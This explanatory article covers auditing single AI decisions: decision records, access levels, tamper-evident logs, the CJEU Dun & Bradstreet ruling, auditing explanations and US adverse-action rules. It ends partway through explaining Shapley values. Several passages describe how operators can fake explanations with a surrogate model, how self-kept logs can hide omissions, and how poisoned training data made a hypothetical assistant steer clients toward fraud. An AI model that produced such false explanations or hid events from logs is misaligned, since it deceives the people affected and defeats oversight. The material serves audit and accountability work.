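# Decision-level auditing of AI systems: how to examine one decision an AI made

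## What it means to audit a single decision

A decision-level audit examines why an AI system produced one particular outcome, such as the refusal of a loan or the rejection of a job application. Most AI audits instead measure performance over many cases. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, the main illustration in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor reports selection rates and similar figures by sex and by race or ethnicity. These figures can show that a tool disadvantages a group, but not which rejections were wrong. Barach (2026) argues in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that people who have to act on a finding need this information, because candidates contest individual rejections and reviewers reopen individual files.

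Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment correctly for 95 of every 100 applicants. One applicant earns €3,100 a month, but the software that reads her payslip drops a digit, the model receives €310, and the bank refuses her. The 95 per cent figure remains accurate. The bank may not even count her refusal as an error, since it never lends to her and so never learns that she would have repaid. Someone can find the fault only by comparing her payslip with the number the model received.

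The practice goes by several names. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls it "reviewability", an idea taken from English administrative law, where courts examine how an official reached a decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls it "forensics" when the examination follows an incident and its findings must withstand challenge in court or before a regulator, and reserves "auditing" for checks before release.

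### The five questions

*Was this input like those the system learned from?* A model's input distribution is the range and frequency of the examples it learned from. Hardly any full-time employees in the bank's past files earned €310 a month, so the model's score for the applicant rested on very few comparable cases. The auditor can learn little about her case from the model's success rate with ordinary applicants.

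An auditor can ask which features drove the outcome. A feature is one item of the input, such as income or length of employment. Feature attribution assigns each feature a share of the output. The shares depend on the reference input, which is the case the auditor compares this one with. The income of €310 may account for most of the low score when the comparison is with an average approved applicant, but it accounts for none of it when the comparison is with another applicant who has the same income.

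A counterfactual test shows whether a different input would have altered the decision. The auditor runs the system again with a chosen part of the input changed and the rest held fixed. If changing the income field to €3,100 turns a bank's refusal of a loan into an approval, the counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have lent with that income on file. Attribution alone does not show this, because it can give a feature much of the weight in a refusal even when changing that feature would not have led to an approval.

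*How does the system behave in harder or similar situations?* A scenario test puts the system in a specified situation, often a variation on the real event, such as the same payslip in another layout. In a stress test, the auditor picks rare or extreme conditions to find where the system fails. These tests can show whether the lost digit was a one-off error or affects everyone whose employer uses a certain payslip design.

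Production monitoring continuously measures a system's inputs, outputs and effects after release. It is used to detect drift, which is a change over time in the inputs (more self-employed people apply), in the outcomes (more borrowers default) or in the relation between them (the same salary no longer predicts repayment, because rents have risen). *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes the main difficulty, which is that nobody yet knows the right answer when a deployed model makes a prediction, so nobody can calculate its accuracy. The thesis proposes comparing feature attributions on new cases with those on the training data. A difference shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

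### The decision record

An auditor can examine a decision only if someone kept enough information to reconstruct it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) calls a decision record sufficient when it is true and when a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, see how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes justifies each item in the record by removing it alone and checking which of these uses fails. The same test works on the seven fields that an AI decision record needs.

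The auditor needs the input as the model received it. If the bank keeps the payslip but not the number that reached the model, the auditor will enter the payslip's €3,100, get an approval and not know why the applicant was refused. With a language model, the input includes the operator's instructions and any documents the software fetched. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank this assembled text among the evidence that disappears fastest, since it is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it.

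An auditor without the model version may rerun the decision on a different system, because providers can update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it, and they list it as a gap in current practice. Some systems choose partly at random among possible outputs, so an auditor also needs the settings and the random seed to tell the effect of a changed input from chance.

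The output is the model's result, such as a score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is the cutoff the operator set, such as 0.60. If the file records only "refused", the auditor cannot tell how close the score was to the threshold, or whether the model caused the refusal at all. The auditor has the same problem if the file records the score without the threshold, because operators change thresholds.

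Entries for human steps record who handled the case, what they saw and what they changed. When these are missing, nobody can tell whether a reviewer considered the application or merely approved the score. The last field records the resulting action, such as a refusal letter, a lower credit limit or a closed account. Without it, an auditor may be able to explain the output but cannot say what happened to the person.

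When the evidence needed for a verdict is missing, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that the auditor return "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the matter. For example, a lost approval log does not prove that nobody gave approval. Zhao treats the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

A required field can also be present but contain nothing useful. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented records, with one defect in each, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were empty. Brandes then read 25 statements that 25 online platforms had filed in an EU database to justify restrictions on content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the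 item fell under the rule. This count is rough because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, with no independent human coder.

### From output to decision

A model usually produces a score, which an organisation then uses in some way. Cobbe and colleagues note that an automated process may produce the decision itself or only information on which a person decides. Cen and Alur sketch a hiring system in which software sorts applicants into job categories, scores them between 0 and 1, and then applies a threshold to produce a recommendation. An applicant put in the wrong category may lose out even if the scoring works perfectly. Business rules can also determine the outcome. If a bank refuses everyone with less than six months in their current job, an attribution of the credit score does not explain those refusals.

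Barach measured how much the threshold matters. The method replaces a candidate's protected attributes (sex, race, age and their close stand-ins) with those of the advantaged group, holds the qualifications fixed and scores the candidate again. It flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Barach tried two ways of finding such decisions in a public census dataset, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for success in a job application. The fraction of the attribution that belonged to protected attributes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.265, which is worse than guessing (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The size of the change in score reached 0.963.

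This is because the effect of sex or race on the decision depends on how close the candidate's score is to the threshold. A candidate far below it may fail even without a large effect from sex or race, while a small effect can fail a candidate close to it. The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because Barach defined a biased decision as one that flips under the same re-scoring that supplies the signal, which made a good result almost certain. The method also misses any stand-in for race or sex that the auditor did not list.

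### Levels of access

How many of the five questions an auditor can answer depends on what access the operator gives. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its intermediate computations.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
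| Documents only | Stated purpose, rules, list of features, reports of internal tests | How the system should work; none of the five questions for this case |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, versions and actions, if the operator kept them | What happened in this case, and whether the system behaves this way in use |
| Black-box queries | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | What change would have altered the outcome; behaviour in harder or neighbouring situations; attribution by trial |
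| White-box | Weights and intermediate computations | Attribution from the internals |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Whether this input resembled them |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. The possible inputs are so numerous that a finite set of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Queries also don't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. The objection is stronger for single decisions, because black-box explanation methods, which alter inputs and watch the outputs, often fail to identify which features caused the result. A dishonest operator can also exploit these methods to make a harmful decision look innocent. White-box access lets auditors use gradients, which measure how strongly the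 output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

Cen and Alur, writing later the same year, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum. Their main argument is that the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, which may treat the same person differently, so auditors can establish how a model responds to her only by testing the finished model. Queries also protect trade secrets, and auditors can reuse one test on systems of different design. Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal nothing about the developers' intentions or working practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly treats black-box sampling as the minimum, but recommends that auditors also see incident reports and decision logs, and that they get deeper access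 the more assurance they are to give.

The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how a system behaved in a past decision only if the auditor queries the model that made the decision. Cen and Alur omit this condition when they say that such results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product. A regulator who sees only outputs can demonstrate the pattern but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs were corrupted. The regulator also learns that the provider has since updated the model. The firm has the logs and can show that a suspect document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The provider, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples.

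So an auditor can run a counterfactual test with queries alone, provided they query the right version of the system, but a search for causes soon needs more than queries. The quality of what the operator hands over also matters. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that anonymising or trimming individual-level data could sharply raise the auditor's error rate, even on simple comparisons between groups.

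### Tamper-evident records

Logs usually come from the organisation being audited, which may have reason to alter them even when a law such as the EU AI Act requires it to keep them. The common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each log entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, computed from both of these and the entry's content. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and a checker that recomputes the chain from the start finds the mismatch. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) ran 2,000 random trials in which a program modified, reordered, inserted or deleted entries in a finished log, and the check detected the tampering in every trial.

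An insider who controls the whole log can edit it and recompute all the hashes, so the operator has to deposit the latest hash with an outside party at intervals. A log that stops early can also go undetected. The checker in *PerceptFence* (2026) accepts a shortened log, and even an empty one, as valid. A hash chain can still allow for privacy. The *aiAuthZ* design computes its hashes from fingerprints of the content, so the operator can erase personal data without breaking the chain.

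A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues on software that runs an AI agent and logs its own activity. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. Zhao also gives a short proof for omissions. If two histories differ only in one violation, which the operator left out of the log, the log is identical in both, so no rule that uses only the log can tell them apart. The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. For the bank, this might be a credit bureau's own list of enquiries.

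Even a complete and unaltered record may contain a false explanation. Brandes writes that "a false record passes every check" when records are tested automatically. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose a signed packet for every decision that binds together the input, the prediction, the attributions and a counterfactual explanation. They acknowledge that the design assumes an honest issuer.

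That assumption matters because, as *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves, a customer cannot tell from a single explanation whether it describes the model that made the decision. A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give some other reason, and a company can automate the same lie. It decides with a model that uses a forbidden feature, then builds a second model that uses only permitted features and gives the same answer for this customer. It sends her an explanation of the second model, which fits both her data and the outcome. If the company logs that explanation, the hash chain will show only that nobody has altered it since. The deception does produce contradictions between customers, which is why campaigners against discrimination send several people who differ in one respect to the same door. Le Merrer and Trédan tested a similar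 approach on a credit dataset and found that a user who compared several explanations for inconsistencies had a low chance of catching the company.

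## A refused phone contract in Austria: checking whether an explanation is true

A dispute over a phone contract in Austria brought the problem of untrue explanations to the courts. A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, that rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to learn how the company had reached this rating led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

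CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company challenged the order, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had calculated the score. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but declined to, because it thought the company had already complied. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

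That court saw clear signs that the explanation was untrue. The information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as someone who could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet may have made two calculations, sent the phone operator the result of one and explained the other to CK. In that case, every sentence in the explanation could be accurate without explaining the refusal.

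### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert named four items as the minimum and added a fifth so that CK could verify the other four.

| Item | What CK could check with it |
|---|---|
| Her personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the data are correct, and whether the company used anything it should not have |
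| The mathematical formula for the score | Whether the factors really had equal weight, and whether the formula produces her score |
| The value the company gave her on each factor | Which factors pulled her score down |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Whether the company put her in the right band, and how far she was from the next one |
| Scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers | Whether the company really used this rule, and used it for other people too |

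The fifth item matters because CK's own file cannot confirm which formula the company used. Suppose a score has three factors, and CK's values are 30 for address, 50 for age and 40 for time at her current address. Her score would be 40 whether the company averaged the three equally or used only the third. A neighbour with values of 30, 50 and 70 would score 50 under the first formula and 70 under the second, so the neighbour's real score would show which of the two the company used.

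But CK would need the neighbour's data to repeat that calculation, and the GDPR also protects that data. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the company could disguise the identities of other people, or show their data only to a court or authority that would check the calculation for her.

### The ruling

Dun & Bradstreet had not refused the contract, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "decisions" that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice had put CK's case on hold while it settled whether a credit agency's score can be such a decision. It ruled on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Court read the article broadly. The score counts as a decision if the firm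 that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise a refused customer would have to ask the lender or phone operator for an explanation, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Under this test, an auditor also has to find out how the recipient used the score, because an agency can argue that the recipient gave it little weight.

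Legal scholars had long disagreed on whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the dispute. Goodman and Flaxman said in 2017 that the right exists. Wachter and colleagues replied in the same year that the only passage to mention an explanation is a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Selbst and Powles thought the question badly framed, since the binding rights together required explanation in practice. In CK's case the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), which covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. It reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

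The Court ruled that a person may require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must contain relevant information and be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. If the company believes it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

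A company cannot satisfy the first point by sending only a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation, since most people could not follow either. It must let the person see which of her data it used, and it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the operator might tell CK that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

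The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to check whether it is accurate. The Court of Justice did not make this a condition. It required the company to explain what it "actually" did, and added that if there were two profiles, CK could obtain the one sent to the phone operator and an explanation of why the results differed. But it did not order the company to provide the expert's list, and CK has few means of her own to test whether the explanation is true.

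A one-page explanation that CK can understand is unlikely to contain enough detail for an expert to recalculate her score. The trade-secret procedure could partly make up for this, because it gives the details to an authority or court. But their task there is to decide what CK may see, and the ruling doesn't require them to test the formula against past scores. Supervisory authorities could run that test under a separate GDPR power to obtain all the information they need from a company.

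### Checking explanations by pooling them

If the authorities do not check, the people who received explanations could compare them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many explanations they would need. In their set-up, an auditor or a group of users collects cases drawn at random from the population. For each case, the auditor knows only the input, the model's decision and the explanation. The auditor does not trust the explanations, because providers can manipulate them.

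The paper treats an explanation as a region paired with a simple rule. The region is a set of cases similar to the one being explained, and the rule is supposed to match the model's decisions on those cases. For example, a company might tell an applicant that, among people aged 30 to 35 who earn between €1,500 and €1,700 a month, it refuses those with unpaid bills and accepts the rest. If another applicant within those ranges has no unpaid bills but was also refused, her case is inconsistent with the explanation.

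One inconsistency does not prove deceit, since a simple rule will usually differ from a complex model in a few cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore measure the fraction of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree, which they call the local loss. The auditor chooses how much disagreement to tolerate, say 10 per cent, then estimates the share of all explanations whose local loss is at or above that level.

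The number of cases the check needs depends on "locality", the share of the population that falls within the smallest region used by any explanation. If a region contains one person in 1,000, a pool of 5,000 people will include about five whose cases can test the rule. If it contains one in a million, the pool will probably include nobody but the applicant, and no other case could then contradict the rule, even if the company had invented it.

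The paper proves that every auditing method faces this difficulty. For any method, there is some model and some set of explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the locality. The paper also gives a method that, with high probability, produces an accurate estimate from roughly 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the tolerated disagreement, ε₁ is the margin of error allowed around γ, and ε₂ is the margin allowed in the final estimate. If the regions become half as large, the second term doubles.

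Regions tend to contain fewer people as the number of features, or dimensions, goes up. A region that spans half the population on one feature contains half of all people. One that spans half the population on each of ten unrelated features contains only about one person in 1,000, because the halves multiply. A company could draw wider regions, but simple rules become less accurate over them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for an artificial example with *d* features. The population lies on three nested spheres. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. An explanation of a case on the outer sphere consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which separates the two answers with a flat boundary. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the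 population. That is about one person in 20,000 with ten features and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

These results help explain why users in Le Merrer and Trédan's credit experiment rarely caught a lying company by comparing explanations, but they do not show that every credit explanation is impossible to check. The first proof shows that difficult cases exist for any auditor, and the spheres were designed to be difficult. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that one method, Anchors, can give auditable explanations for tables of data with few features. Anchors looks for the widest range of cases that almost all receive the same decision. The expert's list suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a score with a handful of factors in broad bands, and an auditor may be able to check explanations of such a score. The framework also does not cover Shapley values, a common way of dividing a score among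 features, because they do not define a region or a rule.

Passing the test would not prove that an explanation is honest either, since a rule can match the model's decisions and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. Their auditor cannot choose the inputs, which is a severe restriction. An auditor who could submit invented applicants could place as many as needed inside the region, without waiting for a suitable person to apply.

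### When one query is enough

An auditor who can choose which inputs to submit can learn a great deal from explanations, provided they are true. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how to find out whether a hidden model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as sex. A model is sensitive to sex if two inputs that differ only in sex can receive different decisions. The provider returns a decision and an explanation for each input the auditor submits. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs that differ only in this feature. If one pair in 1,000 would expose the sensitivity, the auditor needs on the order of 1,000 pairs.

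A single query that returns a counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether a linear classifier uses a feature such as sex. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. The counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. Because the boundary between acceptance and refusal is flat, the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, and the direction of that path depends only on the weights. Suppose the weights are 2 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for sex. The nearest accepted input might have income 4 units higher, debt 2 units lower and sex unchanged. The changes are in the same proportion as the weights, so the lack of change in sex shows that the model ignores it.

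The other kinds of explanation that Yadav and colleagues tested helped less. In the worst case, an Anchors explanation gave the auditor no more information than the decision alone, although typical ones more than halved the number of queries needed on a census dataset. For decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no splits, the explanation was the path the input took through the tree. In a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit data, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to detect sensitivity to sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

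Both papers can be right, because *XAudit* assumes the explanations are true and measures how much work they save, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the work of checking whether they are true. Yadav and colleagues note that if a lying provider takes all its decisions and explanations from a different model, no auditor can detect this through queries. They suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, who answers in the provider's place.

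If the decisions are real and only the explanations are false, the auditor can test a counterfactual explanation by submitting the changed input and seeing whether the decision flips, which takes one query. The auditor then checks that no smaller change would also flip it by sampling inputs closer to the original. If one of them flips the decision, the auditor repeats the search within that shorter distance. This search can be very slow for some kinds of model. Verifying an Anchors explanation can take more queries than the explanation saves. Checking its stated accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while testing on the order of 100 random pairs can detect a sensitivity that affects one pair in 100. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects a lie not to use these explanations.

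The form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested is therefore one of the easier ones to check. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that two more years at her address would have changed the result, a supervisory authority could test that claim by entering the two extra years. It would have to use the version of the system that scored her and her other data from that time. The test would not show whether a smaller change, or a change in something the company did not mention, would have had the same effect. The one-query result would apply only roughly to a score like hers, because the score moves in steps and a change within one of the expert's intervals has no effect.

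### Three rights to an explanation, and the logs behind them

EU law now contains the right to an explanation in three places, and the AI Act adds duties to keep the evidence.

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | In application since May 2018 |
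| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
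| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems | The provider must build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | They must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | They must collect and analyse data on performance after release | In practice, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

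Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, set the date of 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that, in practice, Article 86 follows the postponed timetable for these systems.

The directive is broader than the GDPR in one respect. Górski points out that automated processing need only be "involved" in the credit check, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the score. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, a year before its rules apply. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract, paid month by month for a continuing service, is not normally a credit agreement.

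Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, so Górski considers it inapplicable to credit scoring. It matters more in fields such as recruitment, where a person often makes the final decision and the GDPR's requirement that the decision be solely automated may not be met. The logging duties have no such exception, so a credit-scoring system will have to keep logs even though the people it scores must rely on other laws for an explanation.

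These logs may still lack the detail needed to settle a dispute like CK's, or be deleted too soon. Under Article 12, the logs are meant chiefly to help people recognise risks and monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It does not list the items needed to reconstruct one decision, such as the threshold or the exact input. CK won her first judgment in October 2019, and the Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022, so a company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted them before the expert began work. It also could not have supplied the fifth item on the list, which covers a year of scores.

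### Explanation or justification

Even a true explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. Górski calls technical explanations in consumer credit a "regulatory fiction", because companies can comply formally without giving people anything they can act on. He cites studies in which lawyers who were shown the output of common explanation methods did not know how to interpret it. Courts have sometimes required little. A court of appeal in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors. An applicant could not learn from these which factor decided their own case. Income might carry half the weight across all applicants, while one applicant is refused because of a poor credit history. Such a disclosure is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's later view that the right extends to the result in the person's own case.

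Górski wants companies to give a justification instead, consisting of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the outcome. He compares the lender to a judge, who must give reasons but doesn't have to record what went on in their brain. A judge cannot simply report that an expert witness reached a conclusion, and in the same way a bank should not be able to justify a decision only by citing an agency's score. European data protection guidelines already ask for part of this, because companies are meant to say which categories of data they used and why these are relevant.

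The strength of this proposal is that an applicant can challenge a justification without access to the model. If a company cannot say why time at an address is relevant to a €10 phone bill, she has an argument whatever formula it used. But someone can write a convincing justification for a decision made on other grounds, as Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer does. A justification shows whether good reasons for the refusal exist, but an auditor still needs the input, the score and the rule that produced it to learn whether the company acted on those reasons. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, regards explainable AI as essential to the transparency that Article 22 requires. Górski's argument is compatible with this if technical explanations are necessary but not sufficient.

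In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from data protection, product safety and liability law, and from the duties of people who manage others' affairs. Each field needed explanations with different properties, and existing methods did not fully meet the needs of any of them, especially on correctness and on stating how confident one can be in an explanation. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

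Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods. He acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact, and is developing a layer of expert-written rules to support them. The rules would cover the most common credit cases. Applicants with unusual cases, who are most likely to need a reliable answer, would have less protection against a justification that reads well but is false.

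## Refused credit in the United States: naming the features that drove a decision

Lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, so an applicant there does not need a court case like CK's to get them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the rule through which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the lender must state the specific, principal reasons and cannot just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that her score was too low.

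The lender has to name the factors but doesn't have to explain how they hurt the application. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, allows the lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It sets no required number of reasons, but advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features therefore needs a way to pick about four to report.

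The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile" that the applicant may not see as relevant to repaying a loan. The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the automated scoring and a loan officer then refused her, the notice must give the officer's reasons. An auditor who checks a notice therefore needs the record of each stage as well as the model.

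### The rules for AI models in late 2026

The CFPB published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms when none of the entries matches the real reason (CFPB, 2024).

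The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' content. According to regreport.info's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025), the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

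The duty to identify specific principal reasons survived the withdrawal. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), points out that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation, and the commentary on section 1002.9 is an official interpretation. The CFPB did change its fair-lending rules in 2026, after a proposal that dealt with disparate impact (neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group) among other matters, as *The People of America Said No* (Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi, 2026) recounts. But Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), published in October, still describes the duty as current law.

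Bank regulators separately issue guidance on how banks should test and control their models. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the main document, SR 11-7 of 2011, with SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance as *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) and rescinded its own 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. SR 26-2 covers quantitative models, so it applies to a conventional credit score. It excludes generative AI, such as a language model that summarises an applicant's file, and agentic AI, which acts by itself.

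The OCC addressed those systems on 4 November 2026 in its *Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, whose title uses the federal government's new term for AI. The framework includes a sample method for sorting uses of AI into four risk tiers, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). One factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that is adequate for duties such as the notice of refusal. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. The framework is a resource for bank examiners and creates no new requirements.

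Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. It argues that AI models can reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, while banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The criticism is partly overstated, because the framework does treat traceable reasons as a risk factor and Regulation B applies whatever technology a bank uses. But examiners cannot enforce the framework, and Regulation B does not require lenders to have an outsider check the notices they issue. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models, which would address that gap. NCLC (2026) has asked Congress to give consumers the right to know when a lender used AI to refuse them and to dispute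 the result.

### Dividing the score among its features

The usual technique for finding the principal reasons is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 as SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features.

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 680 points. It subtracts 20 for low income, 10 for high debt and 40 for a short credit history. It subtracts another 50 if income is low and debt is high, because that combination is especially risky. The pass mark is 610. An applicant with all three problems scores 680 − 20 − 10 − 40 − 50 = 560, and the lender refuses her.

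Her score is 120 points below that of an applicant with no problems, who serves here as the reference input. The three separate deductions account for 70 of those points. The other 50 belong to neither income nor debt alone. If the lender adds her problems one at a time and adds low income before high debt, income costs 20 points and debt costs 60. In the opposite order, debt costs 10 and income costs 70. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

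φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the value for feature *j*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The term v(S) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The difference on the right is the effect on the score of adding *j* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

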